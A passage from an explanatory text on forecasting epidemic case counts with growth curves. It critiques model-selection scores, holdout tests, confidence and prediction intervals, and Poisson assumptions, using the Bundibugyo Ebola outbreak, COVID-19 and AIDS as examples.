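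The algebra is useful, but the noise test is hard to believe. For the mpox outbreak, with a true K of 29,000, 95 per cent of the estimates at 20 per cent noise fell between 28,998 and 29,002. Independent errors of 20 per cent in about thirty weekly counts would shift their total by roughly a thousand cases or more. For the COVID-19 data, the average error at 1 per cent noise was exactly zero for all four parameters. Either the added noise was much smaller than stated or the fitting routine hardly moved from its starting values. The mpox data also included the peak and decline of the wave, so even a sound test on them would show little about an outbreak that is still growing.

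Bürger and colleagues found signs of a problem when fitting the generalised Gompertz to complete outbreaks. When they refitted it to simulated versions of the Ebola counts from Forécariah in Guinea, the estimates of a parameter clustered around two separate values. The researchers suggest that p and the rate at which growth slows can compensate for each other.

The final size of an outbreak becomes easier to identify as the outbreak progresses. In *Rational evaluation of various epidemic models based on the COVID-19 data of China*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) divided the lower bound of each curve's 95 per cent interval for final size by the upper bound. After ten days of data from Shanghai, the ratio was 0.37 for the Gompertz and 0.01 for the generalised logistic, so the generalised logistic's upper bound was about a hundred times its lower bound. After thirty days, both ratios were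 at least 0.97. They found that no curve gave a reliable forecast before the inflection point.

Transmission models that fit the data equally well can also give different forecasts. In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*, Castro Ponce, Ares and colleagues (2020) added confinement to an SIR model and fitted it to Spain's COVID-19 data. The model described the past accurately, but its predictions differed so much that some contradicted others, because exponential growth magnifies even parameter differences too small to affect the fit. The researchers' institution, Spain's national research council (CSIC, 2020), compared this to the limit on forecasting the weather more than a few days ahead. Castro Ponce and colleagues conclude that nobody can calculate the turning point with certainty before it arrives, or the end of the epidemic even after the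 turning point has passed. Forecasters can still give a range of dates with probabilities.

### How well the selection rules work

If AICc is useful for forecasting, the curve with the lowest score should tend to have the smallest error on later data. Yang and colleagues tested this on nine sets of Chinese COVID-19 data, three from successive stages in Shanghai and six from other places. For each set, they compared models within three families (growth curves, statistical methods and transmission models), making 27 comparisons in total. The model with the lowest AICc also had the smallest error on later data in 18 of them. Picking a model at random would have identified the one with the smallest error in about six.

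That is encouraging, although the 27 comparisons overlap and all come from one country's first wave, which strict control measures ended quickly. Yang and colleagues add that in the other nine comparisons the best forecaster had the second-lowest AICc. Their table for Shanghai contradicts this, because among the statistical methods at the early stage, the one with the lowest later error had the third-lowest AICc.

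AICc may rank a good curve first but order the remaining curves incorrectly. The five growth curves here were fitted to the first ten days in Shanghai. Their AICc values are small because Yang and colleagues use a version divided by the number of observations.

| Curve | AICc | RMSE on later data |
|---|---|---|
| Gompertz | 3.9 | 25 |
| Logistic | 4.4 | 120 |
| Generalised logistic | 4.5 | 448 |
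| Richards | 4.9 | 65 |
| Hill | 5.2 | 31 |

AICc picked the best forecaster, but the curve it ranked last came second.

Yang and colleagues also noticed that the logistic curve underestimated the final count in all nine data sets and the Gompertz curve overestimated it, and they suggested using the two as lower and upper bounds. But in their follow-up on four other countries, Malaysia's count exceeded the Gompertz forecast. Within six weeks, the Bundibugyo outbreak had passed the final sizes estimated by both curves.

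Simulations can test whether a score identifies the curve that generated the data. Spiess and Neumeyer used them to test AICc and R-squared. In *Accuracy of goodness-of-fit criteria for nonlinear regression*, Silva e Silva, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 data sets from each of four curves and fitted all four curves to each data set. AICc, BIC and RMSE each identified the true curve in 100 per cent of the data sets for the logistic, 98 per cent for the Gompertz, 83 per cent for the von Bertalanffy and 46 per cent for the Brody, a curve whose growth slows from the start.

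The three scores agree because every curve in the study has three parameters, so the penalties cancel and each score selects the curve with the smallest squared error. The study therefore doesn't test whether penalties work. It recommends the mean absolute error and R-squared ahead of AICc, but the evidence for R-squared is doubtful. By the formulas in the paper, R-squared and RMSE must select the same curve, yet R-squared reportedly identified the logistic in 98 per cent of the data sets, compared with 100 for RMSE, and the von Bertalanffy in 87 per cent, compared with 83. The mean absolute error did slightly better than AICc on three of the four curves, probably because the simulated scatter grew with the size of the measurements and squaring gave the noisiest ones too much influence.

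Even a well-supported choice of curve can fail if the outbreak changes course. Liu, Tang and Xiao (2015), in *Model Selection and Evaluation Based on Emerging Infectious Disease Data Sets*, compared four curves on running totals of H1N1 influenza from a hospital in Xi'an, China, covering 3 to 21 September 2009. The logistic had the lowest AIC, 249, followed by the Richards with 254 and the Gompertz with 362. The logistic gave a final size of 1,013, with a 95 per cent interval from 996 to 1,030. That interval is narrow for a curve whose estimated turning point fell several days after the data ended. A second, larger wave then began before the first had levelled off, and none of the four curves can represent a second wave.

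### Looking at the residuals

With normal errors, R-squared, RMSE, AICc and BIC all depend on the residuals only through the sum of their squares, so reordering the residuals would not change any of these scores. A plot of the residuals against time shows whether the curve misses at random or stays on one side of the data for weeks.

Drawing the fitted curve over the counts can reveal a serious error. In January 2020, researchers at China's disease-control agency estimated from the first 425 confirmed cases in Wuhan that COVID-19 cases were doubling every 7.4 days. Zhao (2021), in *Small Data, Big Time*, fitted an exponential curve to the same study's daily counts of people falling ill and found a doubling time of 3.7 days. A graph of both curves shows that only the faster one follows the counts. Zhao argues that such a graph would have exposed the mistake while the estimate was influencing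 how governments responded.

The Gompertz residuals for the 13 tabulated Bundibugyo totals, in order of date, are

−43, −37, −51, +9, −2, +57, +57, +5, −25, −44, −51, +2, +46

These are the runs of misses mentioned earlier. Apart from the residual of −2, which is practically zero, the signs form only four blocks. Six positive and six negative signs shuffled at random would form four or fewer blocks about 7 per cent of the time. The pattern is weak evidence against the curve, particularly since errors shared between running totals also produce blocks.

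The last block, where the Gompertz curve is too low, matters most for a forecast. Between reports 50 and 61, the residual climbs from −51 to +46 because the country reported 545 new cases while the curve rose by only 447. The curve was flattening by mid-July even though the reported total was not. The quadratic's residuals show no such drift, and the last four are within 17 cases of zero.

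## Testing a curve on cases reported after it was fitted

The residuals suggested in mid-July that the Gompertz curve was flattening too early, but only counts from outside the fit could confirm it.

### Holdout and rolling-origin tests

A holdout test splits the data at one date. The analyst fits the curve to the earlier counts and compares its forecast with the later ones. A single split can be lucky or unlucky, so a rolling-origin test repeats the exercise from a series of dates:

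1. Fix a forecast origin and remove every count after it.
2. Fit the curve to the remaining counts, estimating all its parameters afresh.
3. Extend the curve to horizons chosen in advance, such as 7, 14 and 28 days, and record the forecasts.
4. Wait for the counts on those dates, or uncover them if they already exist.
5. Score the forecasts, and score a naive baseline on the same dates.
6. Move the origin forward and start again.

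The errors should be averaged separately for each horizon, because a curve that does well a week ahead can be useless two months ahead.

The held-out counts must all come after the origin. Some analysts remove points at random instead. That is a sound test for patients in no particular order, but a very easy one for a running total, because anyone can estimate a missing total from those on either side without knowing where the outbreak is going. If report 25 were missing from the Bundibugyo series, for example, the midpoint of the totals at reports 20 and 30 (381 and 782) would be 582, within 3 per cent of the 598 cases reported.

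Testing a curve on old counts held back from the fit is quicker than waiting for new ones, but it makes cheating easier, even by accident. An analyst who tries five curves and publishes the one with the smallest error on the held-back counts has used those counts to choose the curve. That error is too low an estimate of the error on new counts, so the curve needs another test on counts not used to choose it.

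### Four forecasts of one count

Mwenebitu and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on the Gompertz curve. They refitted it to the data up to reports 39, 44, 50 and 55, and each time forecast the total at report 61. The actual total was 2,073. The last two columns of the table add a naive baseline, which continues the average daily increase between the last two tabulated reports.

| Last report used | Gompertz forecast for report 61 | Error | Recent increase continued | Error |
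|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 1,514 | −27.0% | 1,895 (from report 40) | −8.6% |
| 44 | 1,620 | −21.9% | 1,937 | −6.6% |
| 50 | 1,820 | −12.2% | 1,994 | −3.8% |
| 55 | 1,956 | −5.6% | 2,109 | +1.7% |

The baseline was closer every time. In the first row, it starts one report later than the Gompertz, but one day does not explain a gap of 18 percentage points.

The Gompertz errors shrink down the table mostly because there were fewer cases left to forecast. After report 44, the country confirmed another 799 cases, of which the curve had predicted 346, or 43 per cent. After report 55, it confirmed 281 more, and the curve predicted 164 of them, or 58 per cent, even though it was forecasting only six days ahead.

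All four forecasts were too low. Four misses on the same side would happen one time in eight if the forecasts were independent and equally likely to miss in either direction, but they are not independent, so the pattern is weaker evidence than that. All four forecast the total in report 61, so if late paperwork had added 50 cases to that report, every error would have shifted by 50 cases. The fits also share data. The fit ending at report 55 uses 19 observations, including all 13 used by the fit ending at report 39. Mwenebitu and colleagues make both points and conclude that the four checks do not establish a general pattern.

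Even when each forecast has its own target date, long horizons cause overlap. Suppose each week brings an independent surprise that moves the running total away from its expected path. The error of a four-week forecast is the sum of four surprises. A forecast made one week later shares three of them, so the two errors have a correlation of 3/4. For forecasts two and three weeks apart, the correlations are 1/2 and 1/4. The variance of the average error is then larger than for independent tests by a factor of

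1 + 2(3/4 + 1/2 + 1/4) = 4

A year of weekly forecasts gives 52 scores, but they provide only about as much information on the average error as 13 independent scores. Shared training data can reduce that information further.

The choice of origins also matters. Mwenebitu and colleagues left out earlier origins because the sparse early counts gave poorly constrained final sizes. This is understandable, but it excludes the stage at which the method works worst. A forecaster in early June would have had to use those poorly constrained fits or make no forecast.

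### The July forecasts and what followed

Using all the data up to 14 July, Mwenebitu and colleagues published three scenarios for 14 January 2027. The logistic curve gave 2,435 cases, with a 95 per cent range of 2,182 to 2,722. The Gompertz curve gave 3,508, with a range of 3,049 to 4,110. They obtained the ranges by refitting each curve to resampled residuals. The third scenario, which used no curve, assumed that cases would keep rising by 47.6 a day, the average between 30 June and 14 July, and gave 10,839.

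They warned that the Gompertz curve's better fit "does not establish long-range forecast accuracy" and called the scenarios highly uncertain. They wrote that later counts would be an important test but did not carry it out. The outbreak had 8,728 confirmed cases by the time the paper appeared on 6 October.

The later counts come from WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), a series of outbreak notices. It gives 2,124 confirmed cases for 15 July, the day after the forecast origin. The next table shows how far each forecast was from the reported total, calculated from the published parameters. The quadratic is the one fitted to the 13 tabulated totals in the previous section.

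| Date (days after origin) | Reported total | Logistic | Gompertz | Exponential | Constant increase | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July (16) | 3,605 | −37% | −29% | +18% | −21% | −17% |
| 12 August (29) | 4,665 | −49% | −39% | +52% | −26% | −18% |
| 26 August (43) | 5,794 | −58% | −47% | +111% | −29% | −17% |
| 7 September (55) | 6,757 | −64% | −52% | +189% | −31% | −14% |
| 6 October (84) | 8,728 | −72% | −61% | +596% | −30% | −4% |
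| 17 November (126) | 11,613 | −79% | −70% | +2,600% | −30% | +12% |
| 2 December (141) | 12,550 | −81% | −72% | +4,400% | −30% | +19% |

The two saturating curves failed quickly. On 30 July WHO counted 3,605 cases, more than the Gompertz curve's final size of 3,512. Its count for 12 August was above the top of the Gompertz range for January. The 5,794 cases it reported on 26 August were more than twice the logistic curve's final size. January is still ahead, but the Gompertz range could now be right only if the authorities withdrew more than 8,000 confirmed cases.

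For 2 December, when WHO reported 12,550 cases, the logistic curve gives 2,435, the Gompertz about 3,500 and the exponential about 564,000. The constant-increase scenario gives about 8,800, which is the closest of the published scenarios but still far too low. The outbreak passed that scenario's January figure in early November.

Measuring error against the running total makes the saturating curves look more accurate than they are, because the total includes the 2,073 cases known at the start. Between 14 July and 2 December the country confirmed another 10,477 cases. Over that period the Gompertz curve rises by about 1,470, or 14 per cent of the real increase, and the logistic curve by about 440, or 4 per cent.

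The straight line did comparatively well because the outbreak grew roughly in a straight line. New cases averaged about 81 a day from 30 July to 7 September, when WHO counted 6,757 cases, and about 68 a day from then until mid-November. In early October WHO reported that weekly new cases had risen only from 475 to 487 over three weeks. The line's slope was too low, but its shape was about right, so its error stayed near 30 per cent for months.

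The quadratic was closer to the reported total than any published scenario on every date in the table, but this should be discounted because nobody published it as a forecast in July and it appears here with the outcome already known. Its small error in October is also partly an accident. The quadratic was too low in the summer and then grew too fast, so it had to cross the reported total at some point. Over the last 15 days in the table, it gives about 126 new cases a day, while the country reported 62. Checking the total on a single date would miss this, so a test needs to cover several horizons and include new cases.

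On 22 July the authorities finished reconciling their records and added cases from earlier in the outbreak, which affects all these comparisons. *Ebola BVD* (2026), a report by Global.health, a group that compiles outbreak data, attributes that day's increase mainly to harmonised provincial records. Xinhua's *DR Congo's Ebola death toll hits 1033, confirmed cases exceed 2,500* (2026) gives 2,536 cases shortly before the reconciliation. Its *RDC/Ebola : 3.200 cas confirmés, l'épidémie reste en phase de transmission soutenue* (2026) gives 3,200 for 25 July, including 125 new cases that day. The reconciliation can therefore have added at most about 540 cases.

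Subtracting all 540 cases from the count for 30 July would reduce the Gompertz error from 29 to 17 per cent. It would also remove the exponential's brief lead over the constant increase on that date. By December, the same subtraction would reduce the Gompertz error only from 72 to 71 per cent.

One outbreak can refute a specific forecast, but it cannot show that straight lines generally forecast better than Gompertz curves. The Gompertz curve fitted in July gave a final size of 3,512, and both that figure and its range were wrong for this outbreak. The seven dates in the table are far from being seven independent tests, because they follow a single forecast origin and a single course of events, and each total contains the earlier ones. If the response had stopped transmission in August, the Gompertz curve might have come closest and the straight line might have been too high. In the Chinese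 COVID-19 data of Yang and colleagues, the Gompertz curve overestimated the final count every time. Comparing types of curve requires many outbreaks, including some that ended early.

### COVID-19 in 28 countries

*A simple model for the total number of SARS-CoV-2 infections* (Blanco, Stafford and colleagues, 2021), the published version of the preprint discussed in earlier sections, came closer to such a comparison. The Gompertz curve had an average R-squared of 0.998 and the lowest AICc in 24 of the 28 countries, but its estimates of final epidemic size were unreliable. For India it gave a final size of 0.33 per cent of the population, or about 4.5 million people, but the country had confirmed more than ten million cases by the end of 2020.

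In the first of two forecasting tests, they refitted each curve every day from the fifth day onwards and forecast the total on one final day. The exponential was wrong by a factor of more than 10,000 at some point in 15 countries, while the quadratic never overshot by more than a factor of 3.3. The test favoured the quadratic because, where an outbreak had slowed, the final day was the last one before the quadratic's R-squared dropped below 0.95.

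The second, fairer test scored forecasts from every origin up to 60 days ahead, in many cases beyond that final day. A forecast succeeded if the reported total fell inside the range implied by the 95 per cent confidence limits of the fitted parameters. When the Gompertz fit failed to produce all its parameters, it rightly scored zero for that day. The quadratic succeeded about half the time up to 10 days ahead. It tended to forecast too many cases, and the Gompertz too few.

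The result had sounded much more impressive in the preprint, where Blanco and colleagues reported accurate quadratic forecasts 36 days ahead. They got that result by counting any forecast between half and twice the actual total as accurate, which is a generous rule for a running total. Under this rule, the Bundibugyo Gompertz curve would still have counted as accurate on 26 August, 43 days after its origin and nearly four weeks after the outbreak had passed the curve's predicted final size. A forecast of no new cases would have counted as accurate for about three weeks.

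Neither figure shows whether the quadratic improves on a naive baseline. Blanco and colleagues compared it with 18 other models over eight weeks of forecasts for the United States. Its average error was 30.2 per cent, lower than that of eight of the other models. They attributed this result largely to the US epidemic being poorly controlled at the time, since a quadratic cannot predict when a wave will end.

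### How far along the curve the outbreak is

The Shanghai data suggested that a fitted final size becomes more reliable as an outbreak progresses. Tátrai and Várallyay (2020), in *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting*, tried to turn this into a rule. They refitted a curve day by day to outbreaks in Chinese provinces that had already ended. They called the curve logistic, but its formula,

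N(t) = N∞ / [1 + (t_c/t)^p]

starts by growing as a power of time instead of exponentially. Here N∞ is the final size, t_c the time at which the total reaches half of it, and p the steepness. Around the tenth day, the fitted final size was usually 10 to 50 times too large. It then fell towards the true value over the next 10 to 20 days.

Their measure of progress is the ratio of the fitted final size to the latest total:

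R = N∞ / N(now)

After the first phase of huge overestimates, the predicted final size was at most twice the actual size when R was between 2 and 3. At R = 2 it was 1.3 to 1.7 times the actual size, and below 2 the error was moderate. When R was far above 3, the prediction could be 5 to 30 times the actual size, or even more.

The general idea is sound, but the rule has a circular step because it measures progress with the fitted final size, which is the number in doubt. If growth slows for a while, the curve flattens, R drops towards 1 and the forecast appears reliable. In their table, based on data up to 27 March 2020, Brazil had an R of 1.55 and a forecast final size of 5,288 cases, but it ended the year with more than seven million. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had an R of 1.16 and a forecast of 59 cases, and ended the year with more than 17,000.

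Tátrai and Várallyay stated that they assumed constant testing and behaviour. They also meant to leave out places where the trend had visibly broken, such as South Korea, although their table still has a forecast for Guangdong, where a second wave was starting. Nobody could have excluded Brazil on that basis in March, because its trend had not yet broken.

The Bundibugyo curves would also have passed. On 14 July, R was 1.7 for the Gompertz curve and 1.2 for the logistic, which meant the outbreak had reached 59 and 85 per cent of its projected final size, respectively. Based on the total on 2 December, it had reached at most 17 per cent of its actual final size.

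### Farr's law and AIDS

The mistake is much older than COVID-19. In 1840 the British statistician William Farr noticed that deaths in a smallpox epidemic rose and fell in a regular pattern. Under what later became known as Farr's law, the ratio of each period's new cases to the previous period's changes by a constant factor:

(y₃/y₂) / (y₂/y₁) = k

where y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the new cases in three successive periods. If k is below 1, growth slows at a steady pace and then turns into decline. The logarithm of new cases follows a downward-opening parabola, so new cases themselves form a symmetric bell curve.

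Suppose an outbreak has 100, 300 and 720 new cases in three successive years. The year-on-year ratios are 3 and 2.4, so k, the factor by which the ratio changes each year, is 0.8. The curve then gives ratios of 1.92, 1.54, 1.23 and 0.98 for the next four years, which puts the peak in the sixth year. The data contain no sign of a peak. The predicted peak depends entirely on the assumption that the ratio will keep falling by a fifth each year, although the ratio could just as well settle at 1.2 or at 1.

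In *Farr's law applied to AIDS projections* (1990), Bregman and Langmuir fitted a bell curve to the annual number of new AIDS cases in the United States from 1982 to 1987. The curve matched those counts closely. It peaked in late 1988 and fell to a low level by the mid-1990s, with a total of about 200,000 cases.

The reported total passed 250,000 by the end of 1992 and 500,000 in 1995, when about 70,000 new cases were still being reported each year. A broader case definition raised the counts from 1993 onwards, but the total had passed the forecast before then. Growth had slowed, as the curve implied, but a bell curve also requires new cases to fall as fast as they rose. This was the most important assumption, and the six annual counts used to fit the curve could not test it because they all came from the rising side. A rapid fall was unlikely because people were still catching HIV, and those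 already infected could develop AIDS many years later.

### When people respond to the outbreak

Forecasters often defend a failed forecast by saying that circumstances changed. Governments close schools, people avoid crowds, and sometimes the forecast itself prompts them to act. This can be a good defence. The 2014 projection that 27 per cent of Monrovia's population would catch Ebola described what would happen if nothing more was done. Control efforts then increased, so a much smaller epidemic did not prove the projection wrong.

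A changed condition can excuse a forecast's error if the forecast stated that condition beforehand and there is evidence, apart from the case counts, that it failed. The change must also have come early enough to affect the counts and have moved them in the direction of the error. Stronger control measures, for example, can explain fewer cases than forecast, but not more.

The Gompertz forecast for Bundibugyo does badly by these standards. Cases ran far above it, even though WHO wrote in November that the response had "expanded significantly". The curve was already well below the count by 30 July. Many of the people confirmed by that date must have caught the virus before the forecast origin, because the disease takes 2 to 21 days to appear after infection, and testing and reporting add further delay.

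Insecurity, which hampered the response, and wider testing also raised the case count, but WHO attributed most of the increase in late July and early August to the outbreak's expansion. The outbreak had reached 37 health zones by 6 July, 45 by 14 July and 69 by 2 December. A national curve with a fixed final size cannot account for spread into new areas. This is a fault of the curve, because the spread was part of the epidemic and was visible in the data before the forecast.

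If a change in control measures can excuse a failed forecast, it also weakens the credit for a correct one. In February 1866 Farr predicted that an outbreak of cattle plague in Britain would soon decline, and it did, even faster than he had calculated. But Parliament had ordered the slaughter of infected animals that same month.

Blanco and colleagues also use the failure as a signal. They suggest that when a country's total drops below its quadratic path, the wave is beginning to subside, and that comparing the two can help to judge whether control measures are working. The first use is reasonable because the quadratic serves only to describe recent growth. Judging control measures requires confidence that the total would have stayed on the quadratic without them. The forecasts succeeded only about half the time at ten days, so a shortfall a month later could easily be an ordinary forecasting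 error. Blanco and colleagues themselves warn that forecasts that are too high can make ineffective policies look successful.

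## Confidence bands and prediction intervals

Mwenebitu and colleagues gave their Gompertz forecast for January 2027 a 95 per cent range of 3,049 to 4,110 cases, and the outbreak passed the top of that range within a month. Knowing which kinds of uncertainty the range included helps explain how it failed so quickly. A confidence band is a range for the fitted average curve. A prediction interval is meant to contain a future count with a stated probability, so it must also allow for the scatter of counts around the curve.

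The steady outbreak from earlier sections, with 35 expected new cases a day and a daily scatter of 10, shows the difference. An analyst with n daily counts estimates the average from their mean. This estimate has a variance of 10²/n, so the 95 per cent confidence band is the mean ± 1.96 × 10/√n. Tomorrow's count can miss the estimate because the estimate may be off and because the count has its own scatter. The two variances add up to 10²/n + 10², so the 95 per cent prediction interval is the mean ± 1.96 × 10 × √(1 + 1/n).

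| Days of data | Confidence band | Prediction interval | Past counts inside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | ±5.1 | ±20.2 | 40% |
| 60 | ±2.5 | ±19.8 | 20% |
| 240 | ±1.3 | ±19.6 | 10% |

The confidence band narrows towards zero as data accumulate, but the prediction interval can never be narrower than ±19.6. Although the model in this example is exactly right, nine in ten counts lie outside its confidence band after 240 days. If a paper judges a curve by the share of points inside a confidence band, the curve's score will therefore get worse as more data are added.

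### The linear approximation

For a growth curve, the width of the band depends on how precisely the data determine the parameters. The quickest way to calculate it goes as follows:

1. At each date, work out how much the fitted value changes when each parameter changes slightly. These slopes form a matrix J, with a row for each date and a column for each parameter.
2. Estimate the variance of the scatter from the residuals: s² = SSE/(n − p).
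3. Calculate the covariance matrix of the parameters, V = s²(JᵀJ)⁻¹. It contains the variance of each estimate and shows how errors in one parameter go together with errors in another.
4. If g is the list of slopes at time t, the fitted value there has variance gᵀVg.

The two ranges are then

confidence band: C(t) ± q√(gᵀVg)

prediction interval: C(t) ± q√(gᵀVg + s²)

where q is about 2, or 2.10 for 21 observations and three parameters. The method is called a linear approximation because it treats the curve as if it moved in straight proportion to each parameter. This is reasonable for small changes, but it always gives a symmetric range.

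The Bundibugyo paper does not give V for the Gompertz curve, but it can be calculated from the published parameters, the 21 report numbers and the RMSE. The scatter s is 36.9 cases. At report 61, the fitted value is 2,024 cases, with a confidence band of ±52 and a prediction interval of ±93. For 14 January 2027, the confidence band runs from about 2,910 to 4,100 cases.

By January the fitted value has a standard error of 283 cases, compared with a scatter of 37, so adding the scatter would widen the range by less than 1 per cent. The use of a confidence band instead of a prediction interval therefore does not explain why the published range failed.

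### Two kinds of bootstrap

A bootstrap replaces the algebra with repeated fitting to simulated data. Mwenebitu and colleagues used a residual bootstrap:

1. Fit the curve and keep its 21 residuals.
2. Draw 21 residuals at random, allowing repeats, and add them to the fitted values to make an artificial series.
3. Refit the curve to that series and extend it to January.
4. Repeat 2,000 times and report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the extended curves.

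The resulting range extends from 459 cases below the central forecast to 602 above it. The linear approximation does not capture this asymmetry. The two methods otherwise nearly agree, as expected, because they share their main assumptions. Both treat errors as equally large throughout the outbreak, so resampling can add the residual of +57 from report 30 to the first report, when the country had counted eight cases. Drawing residuals at random also breaks up the runs of errors that running totals produce. King and colleagues found that ignoring the dependence between running totals can make ranges much too narrow.

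The Bundibugyo researchers also tried a Bayesian Gompertz fit with a different error distribution, to check that least squares had not distorted the range. They left the results out because no conclusion changed. This gives some reassurance about the error distribution, but it doesn't test the choice of a Gompertz curve, which both fits used.

A parametric bootstrap draws its errors from an assumed probability distribution instead of reusing the residuals. Roosa, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Real-time forecasts of the 2019-nCoV epidemic in China*, applied this method to COVID-19 case totals from Hubei province and from the rest of the country. They fitted a generalised logistic curve, a Richards curve and a curve made of several overlapping waves. For each fit, they simulated 200 data sets with Poisson errors and refitted the curve to each one. They then simulated 30 courses over the next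 15 days from each refitted curve and took their 95 per cent prediction intervals from the resulting 6,000 courses. The 200 refits represent uncertainty about the parameters, and the 30 simulations from each refit add the scatter of future counts.

They repeated this on five consecutive days. For Hubei, the generalised logistic gave these final sizes:

| Data up to | Estimated final size | 95% interval |
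|---|---|---|
| 5 February | 68,730 | 48,730–104,110 |
| 6 February | 67,484 | 52,358–91,421 |
| 7 February | 41,700 | 39,001–44,606 |
| 8 February | 40,253 | 38,528–42,232 |
| 9 February | 38,134 | 37,198–39,251 |

One more daily count moved the whole interval of 7 February below that of 6 February, so at least one of the two had to be wrong. Roosa and colleagues took the stability of the last three days as a sign that the epidemic had reached saturation. Their three curves gave average forecasts of 37,415 to 38,028 cases in Hubei by 24 February, but WHO's *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) for that day lists 64,287. Their forecasts for the rest of China did well, ranging from 11,588 to 13,499 against a reported 12,975.

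Part of the forecast error in Hubei came from a change in how cases were counted. China had begun to report clinically diagnosed cases as well as laboratory-confirmed ones, according to WHO's report of 13 February (reprinted in SciTechDaily, 2020). But the laboratory-confirmed cases were also ahead of the forecast. WHO counted 46,550 of them in China that day, 1,820 more than the day before. At that pace they would have passed the highest combined forecast for 24 February, about 51,500, within three days.

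The simulated Poisson errors were also too small for these data. The generalised logistic fitted up to 9 February had a mean squared error of 69,593, so it typically missed the Hubei totals it was fitted to by 264 cases. The last total in the series, 27,100, has a Poisson standard deviation of only 165, and the earlier totals have smaller ones.

The methods compare as follows:

| Range | Uncertain parameters | Scatter of future counts | Assumed errors |
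|---|---|---|---|
| Linear approximation, band | included | left out | independent, equal variance |
| Linear approximation, prediction interval | included | included | independent, equal variance |
| Residual bootstrap (Bundibugyo) | included | left out | residuals interchangeable between dates |
| Parametric bootstrap (Hubei) | included | included | Poisson |

These bands and intervals all leave out the possibility that the curve itself is wrong. All 2,000 Bundibugyo refits used a Gompertz curve, so they all levelled off. The logistic range for January, 2,182 to 2,722, does not overlap the Gompertz range. Comparing several curves can expose this kind of uncertainty, but only if they differ in the relevant assumption, such as whether cases level off. The three average forecasts for Hubei were within 613 cases of each other, but all three curves level off.

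### Poisson errors and large counts

The Poisson distribution assumes that cases occur independently, and its variance equals its mean. An expected count of 100 therefore has a standard deviation of 10, or 10 per cent of the expected count, while an expected count of 10,000 has a standard deviation of 100, or 1 per cent, which makes large counts look extremely predictable.

Real case counts are overdispersed, meaning they scatter more than the Poisson distribution allows, because a single event can affect many cases at once. One infected person may infect dozens at a funeral, or a laboratory may close for a day and delay every result. If such events typically shift the whole count by 10 per cent, they add about 10 cases of scatter to a count of 100 but 1,000 to a count of 10,000.

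The usual replacement is the negative binomial distribution, which has an extra parameter for the scatter. Němcová, Goldstein and colleagues, in *Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number* (2026), describe two versions. In the linear version the variance is a fixed multiple of the mean μ. In the quadratic version it is

μ + μ²/ψ

where a smaller ψ means more scatter. With ψ = 100, the second term corresponds to the shared 10 per cent variation above. The table gives approximate 95 per cent prediction intervals when the expected count is known exactly.

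| Assumed variance | Expected count 100 | Expected count 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson: μ | 80–120 | 9,804–10,196 |
| Linear: 6μ | 52–148 | 9,520–10,480 |
| Quadratic: μ + μ²/100 | 72–128 | 8,030–11,970 |

If the quadratic version is right, the Poisson interval contains about 83 per cent of counts when 100 are expected, but only about 15 per cent when 10,000 are. The linear version's interval is the widest at 100 but would still be far too narrow at 10,000, so how the variance grows with the expected count matters as well as its size.

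Němcová and colleagues studied how the Poisson assumption affects estimates of the effective reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects at a given time. If the data are overdispersed, with a variance φ times the Poisson variance, the Poisson standard error is too small by a factor of √φ. They checked this by simulating 1,000 outbreaks in each of several settings. With a true reproduction number of 1.5, the 90 per cent Poisson intervals contained it 82 per cent of the time when φ was 1.5, and 50 per cent of the time when φ was 6. Intervals that allowed for overdispersion contained it close to 90 per cent of the time.

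They also tested data from three real outbreaks for overdispersion. They found it in every stretch they examined from pandemic influenza in the US military and COVID-19 in Austria, and in 76 per cent of stretches from the smaller Ebola outbreak in Guinea. In the influenza data, some of the extra scatter came from a weekly reporting pattern that the model did not account for.

The simplest correction, called quasi-Poisson, estimates φ from the residuals and multiplies the standard errors by its square root. For the Gompertz curve, φ is about 12. To calculate it, we divide the squared gap between reported and expected new cases by the expected number for each of the 12 intervals between the tabulated Bundibugyo reports, then divide the sum by nine (12 intervals minus three parameters). Poisson ranges for these data would be less than a third as wide as they should be. Some of the excess variation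 reflects the curve's poor shape and corrections to old records, so φ does not measure scatter alone. A better error distribution would make the ranges reflect noise more accurately, but the Gompertz curve would still level off.

### Half of India's cases

The logistic curve in *Short-term forecasting of the COVID-19 outbreak in India* gave 5.09 million cases for 4 January 2021, about half the number India already had when the data ended on 20 December 2020. WHO's *COVID-19 Weekly Epidemiological Update* (2020) reports more than 10 million cases in India by that date, and the paper's introduction gives about the same figure.

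The Quint's *16,504 New Cases Take India's COVID-19 Tally…* gives an official total of 10,340,469 for 4 January. The Hindu reported that India had passed 5 million on 16 September and 6 million on 28 September, so the country had reached the logistic forecast for January more than three months earlier. The forecast for 21 December, the first day after the data ended, was 5.07 million. Comparing that forecast with the previous day's count would have been enough to reject the curve.

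The paper's error figures may explain how a curve that was wrong by half could have an R-squared of 0.974. The last column below gives the R-squared that each RMSE implies if the standard deviation of India's totals is about 3.5 million. That standard deviation is an estimate based on the dates on which the total passed each million.

| Curve | Forecast (95% interval), millions | RMSE, millions | Published R-squared | R-squared implied by RMSE |
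|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 14.96 (14.80–15.12) | 0.92 | 0.934 | 0.93 |
| Logistic | 5.09 (5.06–5.11) | 1.94 | 0.974 | 0.70 |
| Gompertz | 6.58 (6.56–6.60) | 1.35 | 0.988 | 0.85 |

The exponential has the lowest RMSE but also the lowest published R-squared, which is impossible if both scores use the same data on the same scale. The exponential's R-squared matches its error in cases, but the R-squared values for the logistic and Gompertz are much too high for their errors. The paper reports taking logarithms for the logistic fit, so the logistic's 0.974 and the Gompertz's 0.988 were probably calculated on the logarithmic scale.

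On a logarithmic scale, a curve can give half the true number of cases and still score very well. WHO listed three confirmed cases in India on 24 February 2020. The increase from three to 10 million is about 15 units in natural logarithms, and a fitted total that is half the true one is off by only 0.69 units.

The intervals have a separate fault. The paper gives the formula

X̄ ± tS/√n

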